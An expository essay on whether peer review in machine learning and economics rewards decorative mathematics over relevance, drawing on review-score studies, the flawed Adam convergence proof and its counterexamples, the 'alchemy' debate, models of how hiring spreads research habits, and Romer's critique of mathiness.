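A common rule would make a conference's decisions more consistent without giving relevance more weight. Suppose three reviewers agree that a paper is rigorous but irrelevant, and give it overall scores of 8, 7 and 3 out of 10. The median is 7, so the two reviewers who forgive irrelevance outweigh the one who doesn't. If most reviewers in a field undervalue relevance, a rule learned from their reviews will also give it too little weight.

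Writing the rule by hand is also hard. Noothigattu and colleagues describe an attempt at a 2013 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose organizers wanted "exciting but imperfect" papers instead of safe ones. Reviewers scored eight criteria from 1 to 6, including formal analysis and potential impact. They were told to give a strong accept to any paper with a 5 or 6 on at least one criterion and no 1s. A paper with a 5 for formal analysis and a 2 for everything else, including impact, should therefore have received a strong accept. Many reviewers ignored the instructions, and in a case like this they were probably right to do so.

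NeurIPS took another approach in 2016. As Shah and colleagues describe, reviewers scored technical quality, novelty, clarity, and "potential impact or usefulness" separately, and the area chairs combined the scores into a decision. The area chairs therefore largely decided how much the usefulness score counted.

### Novelty and benchmarks as rivals of relevance

Novelty and benchmark results may deserve some of the blame that critics put on theorems. A benchmark is a standard test, usually a fixed dataset with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare methods. On this view, reviewers accept a paper because its method looks new and beats earlier methods on the benchmark, and they pay little attention to whether anyone needs the method.

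Kargaran and colleagues found some support for this view. They sampled 4,000 ICLR papers from 2024 and 2025 and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to sort the strengths and weaknesses in each review into categories. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels in 84% of the cases checked. They fitted a statistical model that predicts a reviewer's initial rating from these categories and the length of the comments. A category with a larger coefficient does more to separate high ratings from low ones.

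| Weakness in the review | Average size of coefficient |
|---|---|
| Novelty and contribution | 0.47 |
| Experiments and evaluation | 0.32 |
| Methodology and technical soundness | 0.23 |
| Motivation | 0.20 |

Reviewers who complained about novelty mostly cited overlap with earlier work, a lack of originality or an unclear contribution. Those who complained about experiments mostly cited weak baselines, too few datasets, missing tests of a method's components and results that others couldn't reproduce. The motivation category includes the complaint that a paper has no clear real-world or theoretical relevance. Its coefficient is less than half that of novelty but isn't negligible, so reviewers who complain about motivation seem to act on it.

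The categories don't cleanly separate relevance from other concerns. Methodology includes both "unrealistic assumptions", which is often a complaint about too little relevance, and weak theoretical justification, which may be a demand for more theory. A lack of real-world validation counts as a problem with experiments. Relevance therefore probably matters more than the figure for motivation suggests, although these data can't show how much more. The model also predicts ratings only moderately well. It scored 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 for a version that used only the length of the comments.

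A demand for better experiments can also be a demand for relevance. In the X-ray software example, a reviewer who asks for a trial on the second hospital's scanners is asking whether the paper solves its problem, but one who asks for another half a percentage point on a public set of scans from elsewhere may not be asking that. Both requests would appear in the data as complaints about experiments.

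Other studies weakly support the findings of Kargaran and colleagues. At ICLR, contribution scores were more strongly linked to the number of tables, which often hold experimental results, than to the number of equations. Papers with code, data or other supplementary material were accepted 44.0% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the rest. When Kang and colleagues predicted acceptance, ignoring whether the abstract contained "state of the art" lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, almost as much as ignoring the number of theorems. Their test was too small to show which of the two mattered more.

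Novelty and mathematics can also overlap. The NeurIPS criteria for theory papers count a new proof technique as originality, so a paper may earn its novelty score with a theorem. Equations had no detectable link with technical novelty in the ICLR data, but that result depends on the same doubtful counts. The rival view has better support than the complaint about theorems for machine learning as a whole. This could easily be different for theory papers, which none of these studies examines separately.

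### Do high scores go to the papers that people use?

If reviewers rewarded relevance, the papers they scored highly should be more useful. Citations are a rough measure of usefulness. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired NeurIPS 2014, looked up citations to its submissions about seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, they found no significant correlation between reviewers' quality scores and later citations (0.05, with a standard error of about 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, most of which had appeared at other venues, the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

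This pattern could arise whether or not reviewers prefer hard theorems to useful results. Accepted papers mostly have high scores, and correlations shrink when scores vary little. Reviewers' opinions are also noisy. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for harsh and generous reviewers, about half of the variation in scores came from views that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share. When two separate committees judged the same 166 papers, they disagreed about 43 of them. Citations also measure use by other researchers, so a long proof with no practical use can still collect hundreds of them from theorists.

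The 2014 form had a separate question about impact, with the options "potentially major" and "unlikely to be much". Under the instructions, a technically strong paper could score high on quality but low on impact if it might generate little further research. The impact answers did predict the citations of accepted papers, but only weakly (correlation 0.16). Reviewers thus had some sense of which papers others would use, but the quality score, the main basis for decisions, didn't capture it.

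The two committees' scores correlated less for impact (0.27) than for quality (0.55). This is expected if relevance is harder to see than technical merit, as in the model where authors neglect whatever reviewers often miss. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the impact question had only two possible answers, which tends to produce a lower correlation than the ten-point scale used for quality.

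Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor of citations, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, which other researchers then find easier to use. If so, unnecessary notation may lose a paper readers even when it impresses a committee. Cortes and Lawrence can't test this because their data don't include equation counts.

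### A randomized test with machine learning reviewers

None of these studies randomly varied the mathematics in papers and showed the different versions to machine learning reviewers. Such an experiment wouldn't be especially difficult. Organizers would need about 95 unpublished papers that make a claim about a practical problem, with the authors' permission to alter them. Each paper would have three versions that differ by one page. One version would have a correct theorem that the rest of the paper never uses. Another would have evidence about the problem itself, such as a trial at the second hospital. The third would have a page of harmless extra discussion, so that a preference for longer papers wouldn't look like a preference for theorems.

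Before the experiment, a panel of theorists would check that each theorem is correct and unnecessary, and people who work on the practical problem would check that the added evidence bears on it. Reviewers would then receive papers in their own area, each in a single, randomly chosen version. They would fill in a normal review form, including the questions on significance, soundness and confidence. They would know they were in a study of reviewing, but not that it concerned theorems. Organizers would also have to stop them from having an AI system do the reviews, since its ratings may differ from theirs.

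The NeurIPS 2014 data can be used to estimate how many reviews this experiment would need. On that conference's ten-point scale, different reviewers' scores for the same paper had a variance of about 1.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a quarter-point difference between two versions at the 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 380 reviews of each. With 95 papers and four reviewers per version of each paper, that makes 1,140 reviews in all, about 8% of the number NeurIPS collected in 2016.

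If reviewers scored papers higher for an added theorem than for extra discussion, that would support the complaint that mathematics serves as decoration. Scores for the papers with practical evidence would show how much reviewers value relevance when a paper demonstrates it. A larger study could test whether the theorem raises scores mainly among reviewers who admit they didn't check it. Detecting a difference in the theorem's effect between two equal groups of reviewers would take about four times as many reviews as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

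To test how reviewers treat deep results that answer the wrong question, the organizers could change the introduction and leave the theorem alone, since adding a page can't test this. Half the reviewers would read that the hospitals differ in how common each disease is, which the forty-page proof covers. The other half would read that the hospitals use different scanners, which the proof doesn't cover. Reviewers who check whether a theorem fits its problem should give the second version a clearly lower score for significance.

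## What does needless mathematics look like in machine learning papers?

Machine learning researchers publish theorems that their papers don't need, whether or not reviewers reward it. In *Troubling Trends*, a paper for a 2018 ICML workshop of debates about the field, Lipton and Steinhardt criticized needless mathematics along with three other faults.

Another problem is presenting a guess as an explanation. Their example is batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a neural network during training. Ioffe and Szegedy, who introduced it in 2015, attributed its success to reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of those signals, but never specified how to measure such changes. A later paper described this explanation as well known.

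Authors also often fail to find out which part of a new method produced its gains. In 2018, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom tuned several language models equally carefully, and a design that had hardly changed since 1997 beat the newer, more complicated ones. The remaining fault is loose language, such as calling a test "reading comprehension" when a single sentence of the passage was enough to answer 73% of the questions.

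Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that reviewers' preference for technical novelty leads to both complicated models and fancy mathematics, because both make a paper look novel. When Lipton was a new PhD student, an experienced postdoc advised him that a paper needed more equations. The postdoc was describing how reviewing works, not defending it. This is one researcher's recollection, and the equation counts from ICLR give little support to the postdoc's view of reviewers.

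### Three forms of mathiness

Lipton and Steinhardt borrow the word "mathiness" from the economist Paul Romer and apply it to three practices. The most blatant is including a spurious theorem, one that is merely decorative. Steinhardt admits to doing this in a 2015 paper with Liang, which discusses "staged strong Doeblin chains", a kind of random process that has little to do with the learning algorithm the paper proposes.

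Some claims are neither clearly formal nor clearly informal. Lipton and Steinhardt give an example from research on why neural networks are hard to train. Training searches for values of the network's parameters that give a low error. The search can get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change makes the error worse even though much better values exist elsewhere. It can also slow down at a saddle point, where the error is level but would still fall in some direction. Dauphin and colleagues argued that saddle points are the real obstacle. As part of their evidence, they cited a physics paper on random surfaces and wrote that in high dimensions, all local minima are likely to be almost as good as the best one.

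That sounds like a theorem, but it could mean two things. The gap between a typical local minimum and the best one might shrink to zero as the number of dimensions grows, which a mathematician could prove. Or the gap might only be small, say 2%, for the surfaces physicists usually study, and another surface might have a gap of 20%. Lipton and Steinhardt think the claim is partly of the second kind and that a formal statement would have made this clear, so the remedy here is more precise mathematics. They add that Dauphin and colleagues state their broader point, that minima tend to have lower error than saddle points, more clearly and test it by experiment.

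Authors also invoke real theorems that don't bear on their argument. They often cite the "no free lunch" theorem, for example, to justify methods that come with no guarantee. Roughly, the theorem is that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a program is given the correct labels for two X-rays and must predict whether a third shows disease. If all eight ways of labeling the three scans are equally likely, the third label is a coin toss whatever the first two were, and every method does equally badly. But in a real hospital similar scans tend to have similar labels, and researchers can prove guarantees with an assumption of that kind. As Lipton and Steinhardt point out, the theorem doesn't rule out such guarantees.

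"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" doesn't object to mathematics in applied papers. It praises a 2013 paper by Bottou and colleagues on counterfactual reasoning, which covers a great deal of mathematics and connects it to practical problems throughout.

Their examples illustrate mathiness but can't show how common it is. To protect junior researchers, they chose their own papers and papers by established researchers they admire. They write that the Adam paper, discussed below, is evidence of the problem's "ubiquity", but one paper, however famous, can't be evidence that a problem is widespread.

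### Suspected causes and recorded objections

Lipton and Steinhardt say that their account of the causes is speculative, as is their belief that the four faults are becoming more common. They suspect that rapid progress has made the field complacent, so that people excuse weak arguments when the results are strong. Conferences make this worse by reviewing each submission only once. A reviewer who rejects a flawed paper with strong results can't be sure that the authors will fix the flaws before the next conference, or that its reviewers will notice them.

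They also blame the field's growth. With more submissions per reviewer and less experienced reviewers, more spurious theorems may get through review. Overworked experienced reviewers may rely on a checklist that favors formulaic papers. Finally, they think that the press and investors reward the wrong things, though most of their examples here concern exaggerated language, such as a journalist calling a program a "simulated brain", which is unlikely to have been prompted by a theorem.

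The paper records several objections from readers of drafts. One is that a faster, messier research process may make more progress overall. The 2012 paper that made neural networks dominant in image recognition combined several techniques without testing each separately, and some later turned out to be unnecessary. The results were so important, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for those tests might not have been worthwhile. Others are that high standards can delay unusual ideas, as in economics, and that the people who invent methods needn't be the ones who explain them.

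Lipton and Steinhardt accept that these points have some merit, but say that their standards usually require only a few more days of experiments and more careful writing, and that authors should ignore the standards if an idea can't be shared without breaking them. They answer the objection that nobody should interfere with a successful field by saying that careful experimental studies produced much of the success.

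The objections about speed apply much better to missing experiments than to needless mathematics. Testing each part of a method takes time and computing power, but leaving out a spurious theorem takes neither. An author in a hurry has good reason to omit it unless it helps get the paper accepted.

### The theorem in the Adam paper

Lipton and Steinhardt's most prominent example of a spurious theorem comes from *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014), which introduced what became the standard method for training neural networks.

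Training changes a network's parameters a little at a time. For each small batch of data, a program computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the error rises as a parameter increases, and moves the parameter the other way. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter:

m_t = β1·m_{t−1} + (1 − β1)·g_t

v_t = β2·v_{t−1} + (1 − β2)·g_t²

Here g_t is the gradient at step t, and β1 and β2 are settings between 0 and 1. The closer they are to 1, the longer old gradients keep their influence. Apart from a small constant and a correction for the first few steps, Adam then changes the parameter x as follows, where α_t is the step size:

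x_{t+1} = x_t − α_t·m_t / √v_t

Dividing by √v_t keeps parameters with very large gradients from moving much faster than the rest. Kingma and Ba recommend β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999.

Their theorem concerns regret, the total loss over T steps minus the total loss of the best fixed value of x, chosen with hindsight. They concluded that Adam's average regret per step shrinks towards zero at least as fast as 1/√T, so in the long run Adam would do as well on average as the best fixed value. The theorem covers only convex losses, which have no separate valleys to get stuck in, but the losses of neural networks are not convex. It also requires β1 and the step size to shrink over time, whereas people usually keep β1 fixed.

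Kingma and Ba acknowledge in their section on experiments that the analysis "does not apply to non-convex problems". Lipton and Steinhardt call the theorem "perhaps unnecessary" in an applied paper. Kingma and Ba did use their theory to predict that Adam would match AdaGrad, an earlier method, on data in which most entries are zero. Adam did match AdaGrad when they tested this on film reviews, with a convex model and a shrinking step size. Removing the theorem would remove that prediction from the paper, but not the evidence that Adam trains neural networks well.

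The proof was also wrong, as Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2018, revised 2019) showed in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*. They constructed a simple convex problem on which Adam moves toward the worst possible answer. The parameter x must stay between −1 and 1, and the losses 3x, −x and −x repeat forever. The losses add up to x over each cycle, so the best fixed choice is x = −1. Plain gradient descent moves toward −1 because the gradient of 3 outweighs the two gradients of −1.

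If we run Adam with β1 = 0, so that m_t is just the latest gradient, and β2 = 0.1, both v_t and the steps settle into a repeating pattern after a few cycles. The table gives these steps as multiples of the step size. It also gives the steps for Adam with the recommended β2 and for AMSGrad, the repaired method that Reddi and colleagues proposed.

| Gradient | v_t when β2 = 0.1 | Adam, β2 = 0.1 | Adam, β2 = 0.999 | AMSGrad, β2 = 0.1 |
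|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | −1.05 | −1.57 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.72 | +0.76 | +0.52 | +0.35 |
| −1 | 1.07 | +0.97 | +0.52 | +0.35 |
| Net movement (before rounding) | | +0.68 | −0.52 | −0.35 |

When the large gradient arrives, it raises v_t immediately, so Adam divides 3 by √8.21, or about 2.86. By the next step, most of its effect on v_t is gone, and Adam divides the small gradients by only 1.31 and 1.04. After this scaling, the two small gradients together outweigh the large one, and x drifts up to +1. The losses there add up to 1 per cycle instead of the −1 possible at x = −1, so the average regret approaches 2/3 per step instead of zero.

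Kingma and Ba's proof assumed that √v_t/α_t never falls, or equivalently that the multiplier Adam applies to each gradient never rises. In the example, the multiplier rises from 0.35 to 0.76 and then to 0.97 before the next large gradient lowers it again.

The theorem's proof was wrong, and even a correct proof would not have covered the paper's main use. These two faults may be connected, since people who trained networks with Adam relied on their experiments and had little reason to check the proof.

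### What happened after the counterexample

AMSGrad divides by the square root of the largest v_t so far instead of the current one. In the example, the large gradient therefore keeps its effect on the divisor, and x moves in the right direction. Reddi and colleagues also reported that AMSGrad did as well as Adam or better on some small image-recognition tasks. Their paper won a best paper award at ICLR 2018, according to *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

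AMSGrad's own convergence proof also had a flaw, though it had passed review in an award-winning paper that was itself about an incorrect proof. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that it replaced a changing value of β1 with its maximum throughout a sum. That step is valid only if the terms are never negative, and some of them can be. They found the same mistake in Kingma and Ba's proof and in three other papers. The error did not invalidate the method. Tran and Le posted their criticism on April 7, 2019, and twelve days later Reddi and colleagues posted a revised proof, whose result includes a constant factor missing from the original.

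Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed settings with β1 < √β2, there is a convex problem on which Adam fails to converge to the optimum. Most people went on using Adam. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) notes that the developers of GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 used Adam or a close variant with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95, which are within that range.

Zhang and colleagues explain why this matters less than it seems to. In the counterexamples, Reddi and colleagues fix β1 and β2 and then choose a problem on which those settings fail, whereas in practice people start with a problem and choose settings to suit it. In the table, raising β2 to the recommended 0.999 is enough to solve the problem with gradients 3, −1 and −1. Someone could then construct a harder problem, but a real dataset doesn't change when the settings do.

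Zhang and colleagues prove that unmodified Adam converges when β2 is large enough for the problem and β1 < √β2. Their theorem covers non-convex losses and guarantees that Adam approaches points where the overall gradient is zero, or a neighborhood of such points if the gradients from different batches differ there. They also tried 2,500 combinations of β1 and β2 on two image datasets. Adam did well with almost any β1 when β2 was large, and its errors were about 1.4 times larger in a region where both were small. They recommend raising β2 when training goes badly, especially with small batches.

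*Convergence of Adam for Non-Convex Objectives*, by Liang and colleagues (2025), gives the first proof that Adam's final value, not just an average or the best value along the way, converges to a point with zero gradient on non-convex problems. These theorems are much closer to how people use Adam than the original theorem was. They still don't show that the trained network will be good, because the gradient can be zero at a poor solution. Zhang and colleagues also assume that gradients change smoothly, but many common networks have kinks where they don't.

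By contrast, Heilman and Mohanty proved that Adam can fail for every fixed choice of β1 and β2. They used the same repeating pattern, with a first gradient slightly above 2 instead of 3. Their result also covers several variants, including AdamW and Muon. They found gaps in Zhang and colleagues' separate proof that Adam can diverge, though they consider these fixable.

The failure in this example is small. With β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, Heilman and Mohanty's formulas imply that their pattern makes Adam fail only if the first gradient is between 2 and about 2.00005. Adam then ends at the worst point, but the three losses almost cancel, so the best point is hardly any better. The average regret is below 0.00004 per step, although individual losses range from −2 to 2. The theorem settles a question Reddi and colleagues had left open, but this example gives someone training a network no reason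 to stop using Adam. Other sequences can cause larger failures at particular settings.

Researchers may also have adapted their networks to Adam. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht and Rahimi (2017) observe that practitioners adjust a network's design until Adam or a similar method can train it. A network that Adam trained poorly would then be unlikely to be published. This could explain both Adam's good record and the lack of interest in repairing it.

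In 2025, ICLR gave its Test of Time award to Kingma and Ba's Adam paper, which had proved influential in the ten years since publication. In the announcement, ICLR praised Adam's practical success and didn't mention the theorem. In this case, the field eventually rewarded usefulness. We don't know whether the theorem helped the paper through review in 2015, or whether Kingma and Ba included it for that purpose.

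The theorem influenced what other people worked on. Reddi and colleagues' criticism of it led to AMSGrad and partly motivated several other variants, and mathematicians were still publishing new counterexamples in 2026. Some of this work produced useful advice about β2, and nothing in the history of Adam shows that the researchers would otherwise have done something more useful.

### The demand for more theory

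Seven months before Lipton and Steinhardt's paper, the field had argued about a seemingly opposite complaint, that researchers were relying on tricks that worked without understanding why. At the 2017 NeurIPS conference, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award for a ten-year-old paper, and Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy", as the technology news site Synced (2017) reported. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, compares this situation with cryptography before Shannon, Diffie and Hellman gave it a theory.

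Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that useful inventions usually come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. Neural networks worked well in many situations, he said, but the field neglected them for more than ten years in favor of convex methods, because only the convex methods were guaranteed to converge. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there.

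If LeCun is right about this history, the field neglected its most promising method because proofs about other methods were easier to get. But LeCun has a stake in this account, since he worked on neural networks through the years of neglect. In his reply, he also doesn't separate the appeal of proofs from other possible reasons for the neglect, such as slow computers and small datasets.

The complaint had little to do with adding theorems to papers. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that "math for math's sake won't help" and asked for "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would let newcomers learn what experts already know by intuition. In their addendum, Recht and Rahimi explain that by rigor they mainly meant better experiments. They wanted researchers to run controlled ones, as physicists do, instead of trying things until a benchmark score improves.

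Their own talk shows why this kind of checking matters. One of its examples of unstable training involved Adam, and a colleague later traced the trouble to a change in rounding that had turned β2 from 0.999 into 1, which makes the program divide by zero. The apparent optimization problem was a software bug, and finding it required looking for the cause rather than proving a theorem.

A paper can therefore deserve both complaints. Kingma and Ba included a theorem about convex problems but had no theory of why Adam works on neural networks. Deleting the theorem would have answered Lipton and Steinhardt's complaint but not Rahimi's. A simple experiment that isolated why Adam works would have satisfied Rahimi without adding an equation.

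Recht and Rahimi admire how well batch normalization works but say that nobody understands it, and Lipton and Steinhardt similarly object that its inventors' explanation was a guess. Lipton and Steinhardt recommend removing parts of an algorithm one at a time to see which ones matter, as do Rahimi and several colleagues in a follow-up paper described in Live Science's *Google AI Expert*. Lipton and Steinhardt also thank Rahimi for comments on their draft.

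LeCun and Rahimi still disagreed about priorities, though neither wanted theorems for decoration. LeCun thought it unfair to criticize inventors for getting ahead of theory, and told Rahimi to work on the theory. Rahimi agreed that quick, intuitive invention was valuable but wanted the people who were good at it to spend more effort explaining what they had learned.

### Have the trends continued?

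Recent authors believe these problems persist. Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026), in *pAI/MSc*, cite a growing literature arguing that machine learning papers often claim more than their mathematics or experiments justify. The faults they list include mathiness, confusing explanation with speculation, and uncertainty about where gains come from. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a complaint closer to Rahimi's, that the field has advanced largely through "alchemical" experimentation without the scientific foundations of older disciplines.

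This is weak evidence about mathiness. The faults Abdelmoneum and colleagues list match three of Lipton and Steinhardt's four, so they may partly be repeating the 2018 diagnosis, and they don't measure how often any of the faults occurs. They also cite the persistence of these faults as part of their case for the AI software they were introducing, which writes machine learning papers. They designed the software to keep a paper's mathematics aligned with its experiments. It also has AI agents debate each project, with one arguing for questions that matter to practitioners and another for rigorous and novel theory.

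Researchers could find out whether spurious theorems have become more common by counting them in random samples of papers from, say, 2015 and 2025. Two specialists would separately judge whether each theorem supports its paper's main claims. The researchers would have to decide in advance how to treat a theorem like Kingma and Ba's, which has no bearing on neural networks but helped to predict the result on film reviews. If specialists often disagreed about such cases, the count would be unreliable, and reviewers would be unlikely to penalize spurious theorems consistently.

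## How do hiring and promotion pass the preference on, and did economics correct it?

A theorem that helps a paper through review may also help its author get a job. Professors teach their students to write the kind of paper that got the professors hired. Hiring and promotion could therefore preserve a preference for technique long after the reviewers who started it have retired. Economists have argued about this since at least the early 1980s. Their leading journals have since moved from theory toward data, so economics offers some evidence on whether a field can correct itself.

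### How a habit spreads through jobs

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models how poor research methods could spread even if nobody cheats or deliberately adopts them. Labs use different methods, some methods lead to more publications, and students learn their methods from their supervisors. These three conditions are enough for natural selection to favor the methods that lead to more publications.

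The model has 100 labs that test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Each lab has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100, which represents the care it takes to avoid false positives. Care takes time, so in each round a lab starts a new study with probability 1 − 0.2·log₁₀(e). In one version of the model, every lab detects 80% of the true hypotheses it tests, and also finds support for a share α of the false ones:

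α = 0.8 / (1 + 0.2·e)

Journals publish every positive result and no negative ones. The table applies these formulas to a careful lab, which makes the same effort all labs start with, and to a hasty one. It covers 100 rounds, about the average lifetime of a lab.

| Over 100 rounds | Careful lab (e = 75) | Hasty lab (e = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies started | 62.5 | 80 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 27% |
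| True findings published | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| False findings published | 2.8 | 19.2 |
| Total papers | 7.8 | 25.6 |

At the end of each round, the program picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten labs at random again, and the one with the best publication record becomes the parent of a replacement lab. The new lab copies its parent's methods, with an occasional small random change. This represents a professor retiring and a search committee hiring a student from the most productive of ten labs.

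Suppose 20 of the 100 labs are hasty and all the labs are about the same age. A random sample of ten labs will include at least one hasty lab about 90% of the time, and that lab will usually have the most papers. The hasty fifth of the labs will therefore train almost nine in ten of the new lab heads. This happens even though nobody prefers false results, because the committee hires from the lab that published most.

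In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, effort fell and the share of false discoveries rose. Even a small cut in effort can start the decline. By their formulas, a lab that lowers its effort from 75 to 74 publishes about 0.6% more, and its successors can cut their effort a little further.

In one version of Smaldino and McElreath's model, half of all studies repeated earlier ones, and a lab whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from publishing the paper. Replication slowed the decline in effort, but effort still eventually fell to the minimum.

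The result doesn't depend on a rule as harsh as picking the best of ten labs. A follow-up model, *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, includes a version where any lab can become the parent, with a probability proportional to its number of papers. The results were only slightly less dramatic. Under this rule, the hasty labs in the example above would still train about 45% of the new lab heads.

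We can't tell from the model how fast a real field would change. Each simulation ran for a million rounds, enough to replace every lab about 10,000 times.

Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of this process in real research. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, in the social and behavioral sciences from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 0.24 and hadn't risen, although methodologists had been urging researchers to improve it since 1962. On hiring, they cite a study of evolutionary biologists hired by the CNRS, the French national research organization. New recruits averaged 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. Both findings fit the model, but they don't show that selection was the cause. For example, papers now have more authors, so each researcher can list more papers.

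### When the trait is display of technique

Students can pick up a taste for hard proofs as easily as a habit of running small studies, and perhaps more easily, since supervisors teach proof techniques on purpose. But hard proofs take more time than careless methods, so a technical lab has to make up for its slower pace.

Suppose a lab finishes four plain papers a year and conferences accept a quarter of them, so it publishes one. If adding theorems slows the lab to three papers a year, conferences must accept more than a third of them for the lab to publish more than before. Equations are only weakly linked to review scores at ICLR, so there is little reason to expect such a large gain in acceptance across machine learning as a whole. Theory areas could still see a gain that large, and if a decorative theorem takes only a few days, a much smaller gain would be enough.

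The reviewers also change along with the field. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, journals follow a fixed rule, but real program committees consist of people whose papers earlier committees accepted. Suppose reviewers from technical labs accept 40% of technical papers, other reviewers accept 20%, and everyone accepts 30% of plain papers. Ignoring the extra time that proofs take, technical labs' share of the field falls while their graduates make up less than half of the reviewers and rises once they make up more than half. Two fields with the same rules could end up at opposite extremes because they started on different sides of that halfway point. Ellison's model of journal standards likewise has more than one stable outcome.

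Replication can expose a false positive, but a correct theorem about the wrong question will pass every check of its proof. Such a theorem does less damage than a false finding, however, because it remains true and someone may find a use for it later.

### Training and tenure in economics

Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel Prize in economics, described a similar process in a 1982 letter to *Science*. In extracts reprinted in Economic Sociology's *Academic Economics* (2022), he complained that economics journals were full of formulas leading from arbitrary assumptions to "precisely stated but irrelevant theoretical conclusions". He wrote that many economists had trained as mathematicians and never learned systematic fact-finding.

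Leontief expected this to last as long as senior professors at the leading departments tightly controlled the training, promotion and research of younger ones. He compared their methods to those used at the Marines' boot camp on Parris Island. His letter is a polemic by someone who had long felt at odds with the profession, and the extracts don't include evidence about who got hired. But it shows that a prominent insider blamed promotion for the problem more than forty years ago.

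Selection can also start before anyone has published a paper. David Colander studied economics graduate students with Arjo Klamer in the 1980s and returned to the subject in a later book. In passages that Econlib quotes, he writes that many students in the early 1980s expected graduate school to resemble their undergraduate courses, while almost all the students in the later study knew it would not. He writes that the later students had in effect been "prescreened to be comfortable with the mathematics", and that departments had become better at choosing students who suited their approach.

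This makes student opinion hard to interpret. If students who dislike the mathematics stop applying, complaints will fall even if the training hasn't become more relevant.

Colander also describes economics as changing slowly, as economists retire and others replace them. About 30% had turned over in the fifteen years since the first study. At that rate, replacing everyone would take about fifty years.

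Mathematical skill doesn't seem to decide careers by itself. A study reported by Inside Higher Ed examined what predicts whether economics students finish their doctorates, publish and get jobs at leading departments, and found no "single path to success". That counts mildly against the idea that departments select for one narrow type, although everyone in the study had already got through admissions.

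The best evidence on promotion concerns journals. In *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, Heckman and Moktan (2020) followed the careers of tenure-track economists at the top 35 US departments. They found that publishing in the "top five" journals strongly influenced who got tenure and how soon. Their survey of young economists supported this finding. They also found that a substantial share of influential work appears in other journals, so a committee that counts only the top five will miss some of it. They think this practice encourages careerism over creativity.

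Heckman and Moktan's findings show that if editors at five journals prefer a certain kind of work, their preference will affect who gets tenure across the leading departments. But the findings would look much the same if the editors preferred surveys to theorems, so we need other evidence to tell what the journals reward.

### Romer's charge of mathiness

In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), Paul Romer, a leading theorist of economic growth, accused colleagues of "mathiness", by which he mainly meant a loose connection between words and symbols. When Robert Solow wrote about capital in the 1950s, "capital" referred both to a variable in his equations and to machines and buildings that people could observe. McGrattan and Prescott's 2010 model, however, has an input called "location", which has no unit of measurement and doesn't correspond to anything observable. Lipton and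 Steinhardt later extended the term "mathiness" to cover unnecessary theorems.

Another of Romer's examples is a 2014 paper by Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll. They show that an economy's growth rate approaches a positive number, γ, under an assumption about how much knowledge exists at the start. Because that assumption is hard to justify, they offer an alternative in which knowledge starts limited and new knowledge arrives at an arbitrarily low rate, β. They call the two versions "observationally equivalent", meaning that no data could distinguish them.

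Romer disagrees. In the alternative version, the economy starts without lasting growth and later switches to it. The lower β is, the later the switch comes. To simplify, suppose the switch comes after 1/β years and growth is 2% a year from then on. If β is 0.0001, that takes 10,000 years. An economist who measures growth in year 200 will find none, although the economy will eventually grow at 2% a year.

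The growth rate depends on the order of two limits. It is γ if time goes to infinity before β goes to zero, and zero if β goes to zero first. Lucas and Moll use the first order, but people can only measure growth at a particular date. Romer and others pointed this out before publication, but Lucas and Moll kept the claim, and the *Journal of Political Economy* published the paper.

Romer also mentions an error in an earlier paper by Lucas. A proof required a fraction to be less than 1, but a formula on the same page implied it was greater than 1. Romer doesn't count this as mathiness, since anyone can make such a slip. He is more concerned that colleagues, reviewers and editors all missed it, and suspects that they no longer pay attention to the mathematics. The flawed proof in the Adam paper got through review in much the same way.

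Romer compares mathematical papers to used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay extra for a good one, so owners of good cars stop selling. He predicts that if mathiness continues, readers who keep wasting time on it will stop taking any paper with equations seriously, and careful theorists will give up. Unlike the usual critics of formalism, he expects the reward for mathematics to collapse along with its quality.

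Romer attributes mathiness mainly to a dispute over theory, not to publication incentives. He thinks the economists he criticizes used it because they were losing the argument for models in which no firm can influence prices. Romer had a stake in that argument, since his own best-known model gives firms some power over prices.

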